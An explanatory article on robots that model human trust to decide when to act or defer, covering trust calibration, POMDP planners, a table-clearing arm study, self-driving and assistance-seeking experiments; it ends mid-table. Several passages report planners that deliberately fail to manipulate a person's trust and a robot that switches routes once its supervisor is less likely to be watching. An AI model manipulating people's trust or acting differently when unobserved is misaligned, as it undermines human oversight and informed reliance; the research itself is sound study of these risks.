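# How robots model human trust to decide when to assist and when to defer

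## Trust, theory of mind and the choice between acting and deferring

A trust-aware robot chooses its actions partly by estimating how far a person trusts it. Research on such robots belongs to human-robot interaction, a field that draws on robotics, psychology and older research on how operators use automatic machinery. The robots range from table-clearing arms to drones and cars, and each needs a rule for when to act, when to offer help and when to defer to the person.

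Suppose a robot arm and a person are clearing a table together. The arm can reach for a wine glass, start with something sturdier, or leave the glass alone. If it reaches for the glass, the person can let it continue or stop it and take the glass. The arm's best choice depends on how well it handles glass and how well the person expects it to, since reaching for a glass that the person will take away gains nothing. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) reports that, in a task like this, inexperienced participants stopped an arm from moving a wine glass because they were afraid the glass would fall and break, although the arm could handle every object on the table.

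### Why trust and reliance come apart

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent will help achieve that person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the person's behavior, such as letting a robot arm continue or following a robot's advice. A person intervenes by stopping the robot and doing the task instead. A robot defers by leaving an action or decision to the person, including by asking for help. Both can end with the person doing the task, but the person decides to intervene, while the robot decides to defer.

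Some researchers define trust as an attitude, but the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, which is closer to an intention. *Trust Us*, an analysis of these two much-cited definitions, connects them by proposing that people weigh trust as an attitude against the risk they perceive, which produces trust as an intention. So someone with moderate trust in the arm may let it take a steel pan but stop it from taking the glass a minute later, even though their attitude hasn't changed.

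Risk is only one of the things that can keep people from relying on a machine they trust. Lee and See borrow a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions lead to behaviour, with other influences able to enter at each link. Self-confidence is a major influence. Operators who are sure of their own skill and doubt the machine tend to work by hand. In one study that Lee and See cite, errors by a car navigation aid reduced trust and use more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. An operator may also trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on a machine they distrust, as when someone with both hands full of plates lets a robot arm take a glass.

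A robot can observe people's reliance on it, but it has to infer their trust, which is a latent variable. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) lists some observable signs of trust, including how closely people monitor a robot and when they step in. Each of these behaviours also has causes other than trust, which makes the inference difficult.

### Overtrust, undertrust and calibration

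Overtrust is more trust than the robot's ability at the task warrants, and undertrust is less. Human-factors researchers link overtrust to misuse, which is relying on a machine when one shouldn't, and undertrust to disuse, which is rejecting a machine that would have helped. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

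Trust calibration means matching a person's trust to a machine's real ability, which may mean lowering that trust. Lee and See add two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability. When resolution is poor, trust barely changes even if the machine gets much better or much worse. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. If a robot arm is excellent with pans and poor with glasses, a person needs to trust it differently with each. Someone who trusts the arm "fairly well" overall may look calibrated on average but trust it too little with pans and too much with glasses.

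### A second-order question

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and attitudes to others, which people use to explain and predict behaviour. According to *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026), researchers first studied it systematically in primates (Premack and Woodruff, 1978) and then in children. In the standard test for children, the false-belief task, one character puts an object somewhere and leaves, another moves it, and the experimenter asks the child where the first character will look on returning. Brian Scassellati's 2002 paper on a theory of mind for a humanoid robot was the first systematic attempt to apply these developmental models to robotics.

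*Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* objects that the false-belief test treats the child as an uninvolved observer who infers hidden mental content. The objection has some force for trust, because a robot arm at a shared table may change the attitude it is trying to estimate every time it lifts or drops an object. The planners described below model this change explicitly.

First-order theory of mind concerns what the person thinks about the world, for instance that the glass is fragile. Second-order theory of mind concerns what the person thinks about the robot, for instance that it will drop the glass. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), on robots whose movements make their goals obvious, expresses a second-order belief for a robot R and an observer O as "R thinks that [O thinks that R's goal is G]". A robot's estimate of how much a person trusts it has the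 same structure, because it is an estimate of the person's attitude toward the robot.

Some researchers use the term more strictly, including Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), who reserve it in *What Do You Think I Think?* for beliefs about another agent's beliefs. By that definition, it could be said that doubting a robot's grip is not second-order, because the doubt is about a physical ability. The broader sense is the one that fits trust. In their experiment, people taught a card-sorting rule to a virtual agent, which kept a running model of what the teacher thought it had learned. When that model differed from what the agent actually knew, the agent told the teacher what it was still unsure of. Across the 30 people in the analysis, the teachers then placed more informative cards. But Callaghan and colleagues used the nested model only to keep track of beliefs, not to plan, because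 planning over beliefs about beliefs quickly becomes intractable. Trust-aware robots usually reduce the person's view of the robot to one number or a few levels, which makes it simple enough to use in planning.

Lee and See concluded early on that trust between people and machines lacks a symmetry found in trust between people. Two people are each aware of the other's trust, and how people think others see them affects what they do. In a simulated pasteurisation plant, operators who thought they came across as untrustworthy were more willing to hand control of a pump to what they believed was another person. The effect disappeared with an automatic controller. A robot that estimates how much a person trusts it supplies part of the missing symmetry, on the machine's side.

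### From a single rating to trust that moves

The idea that trust might govern how people use machines, as it governs how they deal with each other, goes back at least to the engineer Thomas Sheridan in the 1970s. In the 1980s Muir developed it into a research programme on trust between humans and machines, and calibrating that trust was a central aim. The experiments that followed used simulated pasteurisation plants, in which operators could run parts of the process by hand or leave them to automatic controllers.

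A questionnaire at the end of a session gives one trust rating for the whole session, which is of little use to a robot deciding what to do about the fourth object on the table. (Whether questionnaires capture trust at all is a separate problem.) Lee and Moray instead asked operators for ratings repeatedly as the plant ran and developed faults. In the first of four experiments in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) found that a fault's effect on trust spread over several trials. Lee and See describe the pattern as roughly exponential, with the largest effect coming at once and the rest tapering off, so trust has a kind of inertia.

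Lee also built a time-series model that accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in operators' use of three automatic controllers. Those figures are high for human behaviour, but the model used operators' self-confidence and individual biases as well as their trust. Muir and Moray reported in 1996, among other findings, that trust depends more on a machine's worst behaviour than on its typical behaviour. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat their study, a failed replication from 2021. It seems safe to say that trust changes with experience, but exactly how it changes is much less certain.

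In the plant studies, the operator decided whether to rely on the machine and the researcher recorded the ratings, but the machine used none of this information. Roboticists later built models that estimate trust during the task, such as Xu and Dudek's OPTIMo (2015). In *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) started with 1,916 papers published between 2013 and 2023 and kept the 101 that offered a mathematical model of trust and tested it in an experiment. They call a robot's estimate of someone's trust in it "natural trust" and the robot's own trust in others "artificial trust". They note that such models have seldom influenced what a robot does, though this has begun to change.

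### Two models and a planner

The robots that do act on trust mostly share a scheme with three parts.

The trust dynamics model describes how trust changes after each event. It is written p(θ′ | θ, e), the probability that trust changes from θ to θ′ after an event e, such as a success, a failure or an intervention. The trust-behaviour model predicts what the person will do at a given level of trust, such as how likely they are to stop the arm when it reaches for the glass. The planner uses both models to choose the robot's actions. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses the same pair of models for a different task, in which a person supervises a moving robot and can take over when it meets an incident.

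In principle, a person's next move could depend on everything that has happened so far, and that history grows with every step until planning over it becomes impractical. Chen and colleagues therefore use trust as a compact substitute for the history. This assumes that two people with the same level of trust will behave alike however they reached it, which could easily be wrong. Someone who has just seen a glass break and someone who has just seen a pan slip might give the same trust rating and still treat the next glass differently.

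*ToP-ToM* (2023) describes two rules from earlier work for how trust affects a person's response to a robot's advice. Under both, a person with high trust follows the advice. When trust is low, the person ignores the advice under one rule and does the opposite under the other, so a planner that uses the wrong rule will mispredict the person's response.

The usual planner is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a decision process, an agent repeatedly picks an action, the situation changes with certain probabilities, and the agent receives a reward or penalty. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the present situation and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent cannot see the whole situation, so it keeps a probability distribution over the hidden part, called its belief, and updates it after every observation. The arm can see the objects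 on the table but not the person's trust. Solving the POMDP gives a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each combination of belief and visible situation.

The policy maximises expected reward over all the remaining steps, so it can select an action with little immediate reward. Lifting the pan first may be worthwhile because success raises the person's trust, or because their reaction reveals how much they already trusted the robot. This policy is trust-aware because it uses an estimate of the person's trust, which a trust-agnostic policy leaves out.

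### One update, worked through

As an example with invented numbers, suppose trust is either high or low, and the robot initially assigns each a probability of 0.5. When the arm reaches for the glass, a person with high trust intervenes with probability 0.2, and a person with low trust intervenes with probability 0.7. The person then intervenes.

There were two ways for that to happen. High trust and an intervention had a joint probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and low trust and an intervention had 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Bayes' rule gives high trust its share of the total:

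P(high trust | intervention) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.35) ≈ 0.22

One intervention has lowered the estimate from 0.5 to about 0.22. If the person had let the arm go ahead, the same calculation would have raised it to about 0.73.

If there is a second glass and the arm goes straight for it, the chance of another intervention is 0.22 × 0.2 + 0.78 × 0.7, or about 0.59. If the arm lifts a steel pan first, nobody intervenes, and seeing it succeed turns a low-trust person into a high-trust one with probability 0.3, then the probability of high trust recovers from 0.22 to about 0.46. The chance of an intervention at the second glass falls to about 0.47. The planner has to compute whether that drop justifies lifting the pan first. If the arm is likely to break the glass, a lower chance of intervention is harmful, and the arm would do better to leave the glass to the person.

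The estimate is reliable only if the assumed intervention probabilities, 0.2 and 0.7, fit the person. Someone might trust the arm completely but like to handle the family crystal personally, and so intervene with probability 0.7 at either level of trust. That person's intervention carries no information about trust, so the estimate should stay at 0.5. A robot using the standard numbers would instead conclude that the person distrusts it and start lifting pans to build trust it already has.

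### Raise trust, calibrate it, keep it sufficient, or leave it alone

This scheme does not determine what a robot ought to do about trust, and researchers disagree about the aim. The planner maximises the reward its designers specify. If they reward only a cleared table, trust is a means to that end, and the policy will raise, lower or ignore it as the task requires. If they reward trust itself, the policy will pursue it even where the person would be better off doubting the robot. Chen and colleagues show that gaining trust and completing the task diverge as goals once a robot is likely to fail.

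Raising trust was long the natural goal. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) say that it was crucial at first for getting people to adopt new technology. The argument still holds for a capable but unfamiliar machine, because undertrust reinforces itself. Lee and See point out that people don't use automation they distrust, and so learn little about it. The problem is worst for machines that carry out physical actions, because people can't see that a robot arm is able to lift a glass if they never let it try. Too much trust, however, can lead to complacency. In experiments that Lee and See review, people who had other tasks to do missed failures in highly reliable automation, while people whose only job was to watch caught almost all of them. The researchers suspected that the participants' inexperience explained the result, but they found the same thing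 when they repeated the experiment with experienced pilots.

Muir, Lee and See, and Beltrão and colleagues therefore all argue for calibrating trust. Beltrão and colleagues also propose a healthy range. Using surveys of 711 people about police facial recognition and 227 about biometric payment, they treat moderate to high trust as the goal and "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust. The respondents had only watched short videos, and no robot was involved. A fixed range also fits poorly with the definition of calibration, since complete trust in a system that never fails would be well placed, though Beltrão and colleagues stress that the scores must be read in context. The practical difficulty for a robot is that it needs an accurate estimate of its own ability with each object to calibrate someone's trust.

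Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, set a more modest target, which they call trust satisficing: settling for enough trust for the task at hand. They focus on search and rescue, where the task keeps changing and so does the trust it requires. If trust is too low for the next task, the robot can try to raise it. If the robot's abilities no longer suit the task, it can dampen trust, for example by warning of its limits. Or the team can reduce the trust required by handing more control to a person. They would let a slow rover map an empty building by itself, and take autonomy away from an unreliable drone flying near civilians.

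Satisficing differs from calibration when a person trusts a robot less than it deserves but enough to get the job done, because satisficing leaves that trust alone instead of trying to raise it. Under satisficing, handing over control is also a normal response to too little trust. In morally fraught situations, Webb and Hunt expect the requirement to be too high for any robot to meet, so a person has to take over or supervise more closely. Much of the earlier research was about repairing trust with apologies, explanations and promises after a robot has made a mistake, and they count repair as one tool among several. Nobody has yet run their whole framework. They cite their own experiment with 22 participants and two robots, in which changes in trust went along with how closely person and robot moved in step. This helps with measuring trust but does not show whether satisficing works better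 than the alternatives.

The last option is to make no attempt to model or influence trust and to build a better robot instead. People do come to trust machines that perform well, and a robot that does not estimate trust cannot misjudge it or act to manipulate it. This may well be enough where people can watch the robot succeed. It was not enough in the table task, where the arm could already move the wine glass but participants stopped it anyway. Lee and Moray found a similar problem in the pasteurisation plant, where trust did not fully recover after the automation became more reliable. Lee and See suggest that this is because operators who have switched to manual control can no longer see the improvement.

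## A table-clearing robot that plans around trust

Chen and colleagues built a POMDP planner for the table task, with the person's trust as its hidden part, and called it the trust-POMDP.

### The task and its rewards

Three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass stand on the table. At each step the arm starts moving toward one of them. The person sees which one it is, then either lets the arm carry on or intervenes and clears the object by hand. This repeats until the table is empty. The team earns or loses points for each object:

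| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish can | +2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | +3 | −9 | 0 |

A success by the robot is always worth more than an intervention by the person because it saves the person some effort. Dropping a sealed bottle carries no penalty, since the person can pick it up, but a dropped can spills fish on the floor and a dropped glass breaks.

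The arm cannot choose to leave an object alone. It must reach for the glass at some point, and only the person can stop it from picking up the glass. This matters little while the arm is reliable, but a lot once it is likely to fail.

### Learning how trust changes

Chen and colleagues learned both the trust dynamics model and the trust-behaviour model from data. They recruited 231 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and kept the 222 who passed an attention check and gave complete answers. Participants, who knew the point values, watched a video of the arm reaching for an object, chose whether to intervene, and then saw the outcome. The robot always succeeded in one data collection session and often failed in the other.

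After every step, participants answered four questions from Muir's trust questionnaire: how predictable the robot was, how far they could count on it, how much faith they had that it would cope with similar situations, and how much they trusted it overall. The average of the four answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, was the measure of trust.

The trust dynamics model has the form

θ′ ~ N(αₑθ + βₑ, σₑ²)

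where θ is trust before an event e, θ′ is trust after it, and N is a normal distribution with the given mean and variance. An event pairs an object with an outcome, such as a success with the can or an intervention at the glass, and each event has its own α, β and σ. The model is "linear Gaussian" because the expected new trust is a straight-line function of the old trust, with bell-shaped noise around it. A second normal distribution connects θ to the questionnaire, whose score Chen and colleagues treat as a noisy reading of the person's actual trust.

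With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 1.4 for a success, trust of 2 would rise to 3.0 on average, trust of 4 would rise to 4.6, and trust of 7 would stay at 7. An α below 1 therefore gives the largest gains to the people who trust the robot least. The learned model had this general shape. Successes raised trust, most of all when it was low, and failures reduced it, most of all when it was high. Interventions left it level or slightly lower. (The drone case below uses a different formula for the same job.)

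### Predicting whether the person will step in

The trust-behaviour model has two steps. The first turns trust into the person's belief b that the robot will succeed with a particular object, and the second turns that belief into a probability of letting the robot act:

b = S(γθ + η)

P(let the robot act) = S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure)

S is the sigmoid function, S(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1 and gives 0.5 when x is 0. The coefficients γ and η differ from object to object, so at the same level of trust, a person can be more confident about a bottle than about a glass.

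For the glass, the expected reward of letting the robot act is

3b − 9(1 − b) = 12b − 9

An intervention is worth 0, so letting the robot act is better only if b is above 0.75. A person who thinks the arm has a 90% chance with the glass (b = 0.9) expects a reward of 1.8 and lets it try with probability S(1.8), or about 0.86. At b = 0.6, the expected reward is −1.8 and the probability falls to about 0.14, so the person will usually stop the arm.

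The can requires less trust, since its expected reward, 6b − 4, breaks even at a belief of two thirds. The same fall in belief from 0.9 to 0.6 lowers the probability of letting the arm act from about 0.80 to 0.40. With a bottle, the person has nothing to lose, so the probability falls only from about 0.71 to 0.65.

Those bottle figures show a weakness in the formula. It predicts that even someone certain the arm will succeed would stop it at a bottle about 27% of the time, but at the glass only about 5% of the time. In the experiments, people generally let the arm take bottles even when they trusted it little. The predicted rate is higher for bottles because the formula uses only the size of the reward to determine how consistently people pick the better option, and a bottle is worth only one point. Adding a parameter for how consistent people are would fix this.

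### The planner and its two experiments

The planner combines these models with the state of the table and tracks a probability for each of the seven trust levels. It discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. Chen and colleagues solved the problem in advance with an algorithm called SARSOP, which they expect to handle about nine objects, since each extra object quadruples the number of states.

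They then compared this trust-aware policy with a trust-agnostic one, which they call myopic. The myopic robot uses the same behaviour formula but gives each object a fixed b, so in its model the robot's actions cannot change how likely the person is to intervene. It took the glass first, then the can, then the bottles. The trust-aware robot began with the bottles and left the glass until last. The arm always succeeded in both conditions, although participants did not know that it would. Participants still filled in the questionnaire, but the robot never received their answers.

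The online experiment used videos and had 201 participants, 101 with the trust-aware robot and 100 with the myopic one. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly more points (F(1,199) = 7.81, p = 0.006), and the two averages were 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d = 0.4). Participants with the trust-aware robot also intervened 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass.

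In the laboratory, 20 people, ten in each condition, sat with a real robot arm and could press a button to stop it. The difference in points was again significant (F(1,18) = 11.22, p = 0.004) and much larger than online, with d = 1.5. Nobody stopped the trust-aware robot at the can, and people intervened 71% less often at the glass (two interventions instead of seven). With so few participants, that percentage is only a rough estimate. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger effect partly to using a real robot and partly to online participants not paying full attention.

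Since the arm never failed, a team's score depended only on which objects the person let it take. The experiments therefore show that people stopped the trust-aware robot less often at the valuable objects, not that it handled objects better.

### Similar average trust, fewer interventions

The trust-aware robot did not clearly earn more trust overall. In *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), the shorter first version of the work, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues report no significant difference in average trust between the conditions.

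They explain this partly by a primacy effect, in which early performance affects trust more than later performance. Some people let the myopic robot take the glass at the start, and seeing it succeed with the hardest object raised their trust a great deal. Those gains offset the effect of the extra interventions.

The timing of trust seems to matter more than its average level. The myopic robot reached for the glass before anyone had seen it do anything, while the trust-aware robot waited until the person had watched it clear the easier objects. Two groups can have similar average trust over five steps and still differ at the one step where three points are at stake.

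In the later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues built the primacy effect into the trust dynamics model by fitting separate coefficients for the first two steps and the last three. The new policy moves the can from fourth place to second, because a success with the can raises trust more when it comes early. They fitted the coefficients to data from only the 20 laboratory participants and illustrated the policy with a sample run instead of a new experiment.

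### Did the estimate of trust make the difference?

The experiments support the trust-aware policy as a whole, but they give much weaker evidence that the robot needs to estimate trust to get the benefit.

One reason is that including trust improved the predictions only slightly. Chen and colleagues measured how well each behaviour model fitted people's choices by its log-likelihood, where values closer to zero mean a better fit. The model with trust scored −153.37 and the model without it scored −156.40, a difference of about three units. But the model without trust has three parameters, one belief per object, while the model with trust has six, plus a noise term. A common rule of thumb, the Akaike information criterion, subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each extra parameter. By that standard, the two models are about equal, or the simpler one is slightly better.

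Both versions of the paper also report the same two log-likelihoods to the second decimal place, although the first used data from 76 people and the later one from 222. The comparison therefore probably uses only the first 76 people's data. If it covers five decisions per person, the model with trust assigned a typical probability of about 66.8% to the choices people made, compared with 66.3% for the model without trust.

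Even that small gain may not come from changes in trust. The trust-free model assigns everyone the same belief about the glass, so a trust rating could improve the fit just by separating cautious people from relaxed ones. But a planner that relies on changing people's trust works only if the same person becomes less likely to intervene as their trust rises.

The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. The myopic robot starts with the glass, which is about the worst order for a nervous participant. If the robot's actions can't affect interventions, the order of the five objects matters only because of the 1% discount per step. Even with no interventions at all, taking the glass first instead of last gains the myopic robot only about 0.1 points out of a possible 8. This small discount decides the order, which happens to favor the trust-planning robot in the comparison.

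A robot that follows the fixed rule "easy objects first" would clear the table in much the same order as the trust-aware robot, without a POMDP or an estimate of trust. Neither experiment included such a robot. The trust-POMDP robot could in principle do better by taking the glass first when it infers that someone already trusts it, but with an arm that always succeeds this gains very little, because a trusting person would also let it take the glass last. The experiments show that the order matters, but a designer could apply that finding without modelling trust.

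### When the arm will probably break the glass

The case for modelling trust is stronger when the robot is unreliable. When the arm always succeeds, gaining trust and scoring points are nearly the same goal. Chen and colleagues compared their planner, the trust-POMDP, with one designed only to maximise trust, and the two behaved similarly in the original task. In 10,000 simulated runs, the trust-POMDP scored higher by a small but statistically significant margin, which would have been hard to detect in experiments of the size they ran with people.

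In the later version, Chen and colleagues set the simulated arm to fail at the glass 90% of the time. An attempt at the glass is then worth, on average,

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−9) = −7.8

and an intervention is still worth 0. The person ought to take the glass, and someone who overtrusts the robot will not.

With this change, the planner reverses its order and sends the arm to the glass first, while trust is still low enough that the person will probably step in. The easy-first rule would build up the person's trust just before the arm breaks the glass. No fixed order suits both a reliable and an unreliable arm. A designer could write the exception by hand, but the planner finds it from the failure rate alone.

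Chen and colleagues then gave the robot the option of failing on purpose, and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3. The resulting policy starts with the can to test the person's trust. Under the behaviour formula, a person who believes the arm has a 90% chance of succeeding with the can lets it try about twice as often as one who believes it has a 60% chance, so the person's reaction is evidence of their trust. Their reaction to a bottle would reveal much less, and a test with the glass could lose nine points.

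If the person stops the arm from taking the can, the robot infers that trust is low and soon moves on to the glass, predicting that the person will stop it again. If the person lets it take the can, the robot infers that trust is high. It then deliberately drops the bottles and reaches for the glass last, by which time the person is likely to intervene.

Dropping all three bottles gives up at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 points. An attempt at the glass loses 7.8 points on average, so the drops are worthwhile if they reduce the probability of that attempt by more than 0.9 / 7.8, or about 12 percentage points. If they lowered the person's belief about the glass from 0.9 to 0.6, the probability would fall by 72 percentage points, and the robot would save about 5.6 points by giving up 0.9. At the original reward of 1 per bottle, the drops could give up 3 points and would need to reduce the probability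 by about 38 percentage points, so the strategy is much more attractive when the reward per bottle is low.

A planner that maximises trust instead sends the arm to the glass first, because an early intervention prevents the failure that would damage trust most, and it never drops a bottle on purpose. Over 10,000 simulated runs of each policy, the performance-maximising planner averaged −1.33 points and the trust-maximising planner −1.67. The difference is statistically significant (F(1,19998) = 29.42, p < 0.001), as even slight differences tend to be with that many runs, but the effect size is only 0.1. So maximising trust can lower performance, though only slightly in this task.

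This version of the task has been run only with simulated people, who followed the same learned models that the planner used to choose its actions. The runs therefore show that the planner uses its models well, but not whether real people would react the same way. The models also treat trust as a single number, so a dropped bottle automatically makes the person more doubtful about the glass. If people's trust is specific, in Lee and See's sense, someone might conclude that the arm is bad with wet plastic and still let it take the glass. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that modelling trust with several dimensions might be more accurate.

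The model also assumes that people don't suspect the robot of deceiving them. Someone who noticed that the drops were deliberate could react quite differently. (The case of the reconnaissance robot, below, takes up the objections to manipulating people in this way.)

The robot fails deliberately partly because of the rules of the task. A robot that will probably break the glass could leave it on the table for the person, which would be worth 0 and require no dropped bottles. The trust-POMDP has no such action, and Chen and colleagues point out that their arm couldn't talk either. They add that a warning might not work anyway, since drivers ignore Tesla's instruction to keep their hands on the wheel after the autopilot has performed well for thousands of miles. That is a fair point about warnings, but it applies less to deferring, because a person can't over-rely on an arm that never reaches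 for the glass.

### From the table to the road

In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021) applied the same kind of model to a self-driving car that chooses its route. The driver can take over whenever the car meets a pedestrian crossing, an obstacle in the lane or an oncoming truck in the next lane. The rewards resemble those of the table task, with the pedestrian replacing the glass and earning +3 for a success and −9 for a failure.

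Their data are much stronger evidence that trust helps to predict interventions. They showed driving videos to 100 people online, with nine incidents each, and fitted behaviour models of the same form as Chen and colleagues'. The log-likelihood was −359.37 for the model with trust and −446.83 for the model without it. That gain of 87 is far too large for a few extra parameters to explain, although here too some of it may reflect lasting differences between people.

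However, the driving experiment has the same weakness as the table experiment. The trust-aware route met the truck first, then the obstacle, and finally the pedestrian, the hardest case, while the trust-agnostic route began with the pedestrian and ended with the truck. Among 22 drivers in a simulator, 11 on each route, those on the trust-aware route scored higher (F(1,20) = 9.14, p < 0.01) and took over less. Because they also met the easy cases first, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from estimating trust and how much came from the easier start.

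The drivers' trust also changed in a way the table model wouldn't predict. On the trust-aware route, average trust fell as the car dealt with the obstacle and again at the pedestrian. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the riskier situations may explain the decline. If so, people can trust a robot less after it succeeds if the situation frightened them.

They also treat trust as one goal among several. On their map, the shortest route differs from the route that leaves the driver with the most trust at the destination, and a third route offers a compromise. The planner computes the best available trade-offs and lets the user choose between them.

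### Writing trust into the task

In the trust-POMDP, trust matters only through its effect on points. Yu, Dong and colleagues instead made trust part of the task specification in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*. Temporal logic is a formal language for stating what must happen, in what order, and what must hold throughout. Their version can also refer to the robot's beliefs, so a designer can set requirements on estimated trust as well as on the route.

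In one of their tasks, a car must visit intersections G, J and L in that order, never let the driver's trust drop too low on the way, and arrive at L with at least a 50% probability that trust is 6 or 7. A program translates the formula for this task into an automaton, which tracks how much of the task the car has completed. The planner combines the automaton with the model of the car and driver, then looks for the policy most likely to complete the whole task. An ordinary reward function can't express these tasks, because whether the car has met a requirement may depend on its belief about the driver as well as its location, so Yu and colleagues had to adapt the standard POMDP algorithms.

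Yu and colleagues tested two such tasks with 21 people in a driving simulator. The planner had calculated success probabilities of 0.84 and 0.73, and the runs met the requirements for 18 and 17 of the 21 participants, or 0.86 and 0.81, so the predictions were roughly right or slightly low. The comparison with a car that takes the shortest route is less impressive. The trust-aware car met the requirements in 85% of runs and the other car in 77.5%, and average trust was 4.60 against 4.39. They report no significance test for either difference.

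The method is only as good as the requirements people write for it. One condition is meant to keep trust from ever being too low, but the formula as printed rules out, at most, a state in which the car is certain that trust is at 1, the bottom of the scale. A planner can satisfy that condition even when the driver very probably distrusts the car.

Yu and colleagues also noticed that trust was hard to rebuild in drivers who had long distrusted the car, and that seeing the car handle the same incident repeatedly did not always raise trust. Both observations count against the assumption, taken from the trust-POMDP, that a person's current trust is all the planner needs to know about the past.

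### Less trust, better results

An experiment with people gives some support to the finding from simulation that maximising trust can lower performance. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2021) studies a robot whose supervisor can either watch it or do something else. The robot can follow the route the supervisor expects, or a more efficient one that looks like a mistake because the supervisor's map is wrong. The planner takes the expected route while trust is low and switches to the more efficient one once trust is high and the supervisor is less likely to be watching.

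They assigned each of 79 people to one of four robots. One used the trust-aware policy, one always took the expected route, one always took the more efficient route, and one chose at random. The robot that always took the expected route built trust fastest, but the trust-aware robot was much more efficient overall, counting both its own actions and the time people spent monitoring it. These comparisons are better than those Chen and colleagues used because they include a simple rule that favours trust.

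The experiment was also simplified by having the robot read trust from a questionnaire after each round instead of inferring it from behaviour. The model assumes that the robot's map is correct, so a supervisor who stops watching runs no risk. Zahedi and colleagues note that a robot unsure of its map would need a penalty for failing unobserved, to keep it from encouraging more trust than is warranted. Rewarding a robot for trust can also reduce performance. In the simulated card game in *ToP-ToM*, adding trust to the robot's reward lowered the team's accuracy from 0.74 to 0.68 or 0.63, depending on how it was added.

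A robot can also reduce overtrust without dropping anything. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) describes a planner for a robot that advises people whether to wear light or heavy armour before searching a building. The robot's advice is right 70% of the time, and the planner controls only how much information accompanies it. In three of the four situations modelled, the most detailed display was the most likely to move people from high trust to low, because it helped them notice when the advice was wrong. The extra detail also tended to keep people's workload high, so the planner estimates workload from their response times and weighs correct decisions against quick ones.

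## An object-collecting robot that decides when to ask for help

Unlike the table-clearing arm, a robot that can ask for help can defer before anything goes wrong. In *On Trust-aware Assistance-seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava used an estimate of trust to decide when the robot should defer. Their first version, from 2023, used data from nine people. They later repeated the work with 33 people, in a study they revised in 2025, and some of the estimates changed considerably.

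### The task and its rewards

The robot is a simulated mobile arm that collects misplaced items from grocery shelves and drops them into a bin. A person supervises it through camera views on a screen and can control it with a joystick. For each object, the robot either attempts the collection or asks for help. If it asks, the person steers the arm to the object and picks it up. If it attempts the collection, the person can let it continue or take over.

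An object is hard if an obstacle blocks the arm's direct path to it, and easy otherwise. When nobody intervenes, the arm succeeds with 97% of easy objects and 75% of hard ones. Hitting something or missing the bin counts as a failure. Person and robot share one score:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Robot attempts and succeeds | +3 |
| Robot asks for help | +1 |
| Person intervenes | 0 |
| Robot attempts and fails | −4 |

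If the person lets the robot act, an attempt earns an average of 0.97 × 3 − 0.03 × 4 = 2.79 points with an easy object and 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points with a hard one. Asking earns 1 point either way. So the robot should attempt every easy object. With hard objects, an attempt beats asking by only 0.25 points, and a fairly small risk that the person will intervene cancels that advantage.

The person does much the same joystick work after a request as after an intervention, yet a request earns a point and an intervention earns nothing. The difference is defensible, because someone who may have to intervene must watch the arm closely and judge when to step in. But the designers chose it, and the robot's whole reason to ask for help depends on it.

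### Inferring trust from interventions

The model is an input-output hidden Markov model that treats trust as a hidden state, either high or low. It infers how trust changes from trial to trial using only what a researcher can record: the object's difficulty, the robot's choice, the outcome, and whether the person intervened. Fitting it produces both a trust dynamics model, which describes how trust changes, and a trust-behaviour model, which describes how trust affects what the person does.

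To fit the model, the team recruited 39 first- and second-year college students, most of them from outside engineering, and dropped six who paid little attention or couldn't follow the instructions. Each participant supervised 71 trials, 41 easy and 30 hard. The robot asked for help at random, in 10% of easy trials and 33% of hard ones. Randomizing the requests kept them from coinciding with the moments when trust was already low. The Baum-Welch algorithm then searched for the probabilities that best explained what the remaining 33 participants did.

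The fitted model gives a 0.82 probability that a participant starts with high trust. Trust hardly affects behaviour with easy objects, where people let the robot act with probability 1 at high trust and 0.97 at low trust. With hard objects, the probabilities are 0.94 and 0.43.

The middle column of the table below gives the estimates for how trust changes. The last column gives each estimate's standard error, a measure of how far off the estimate could easily be.

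| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high | Standard error of the recovery estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
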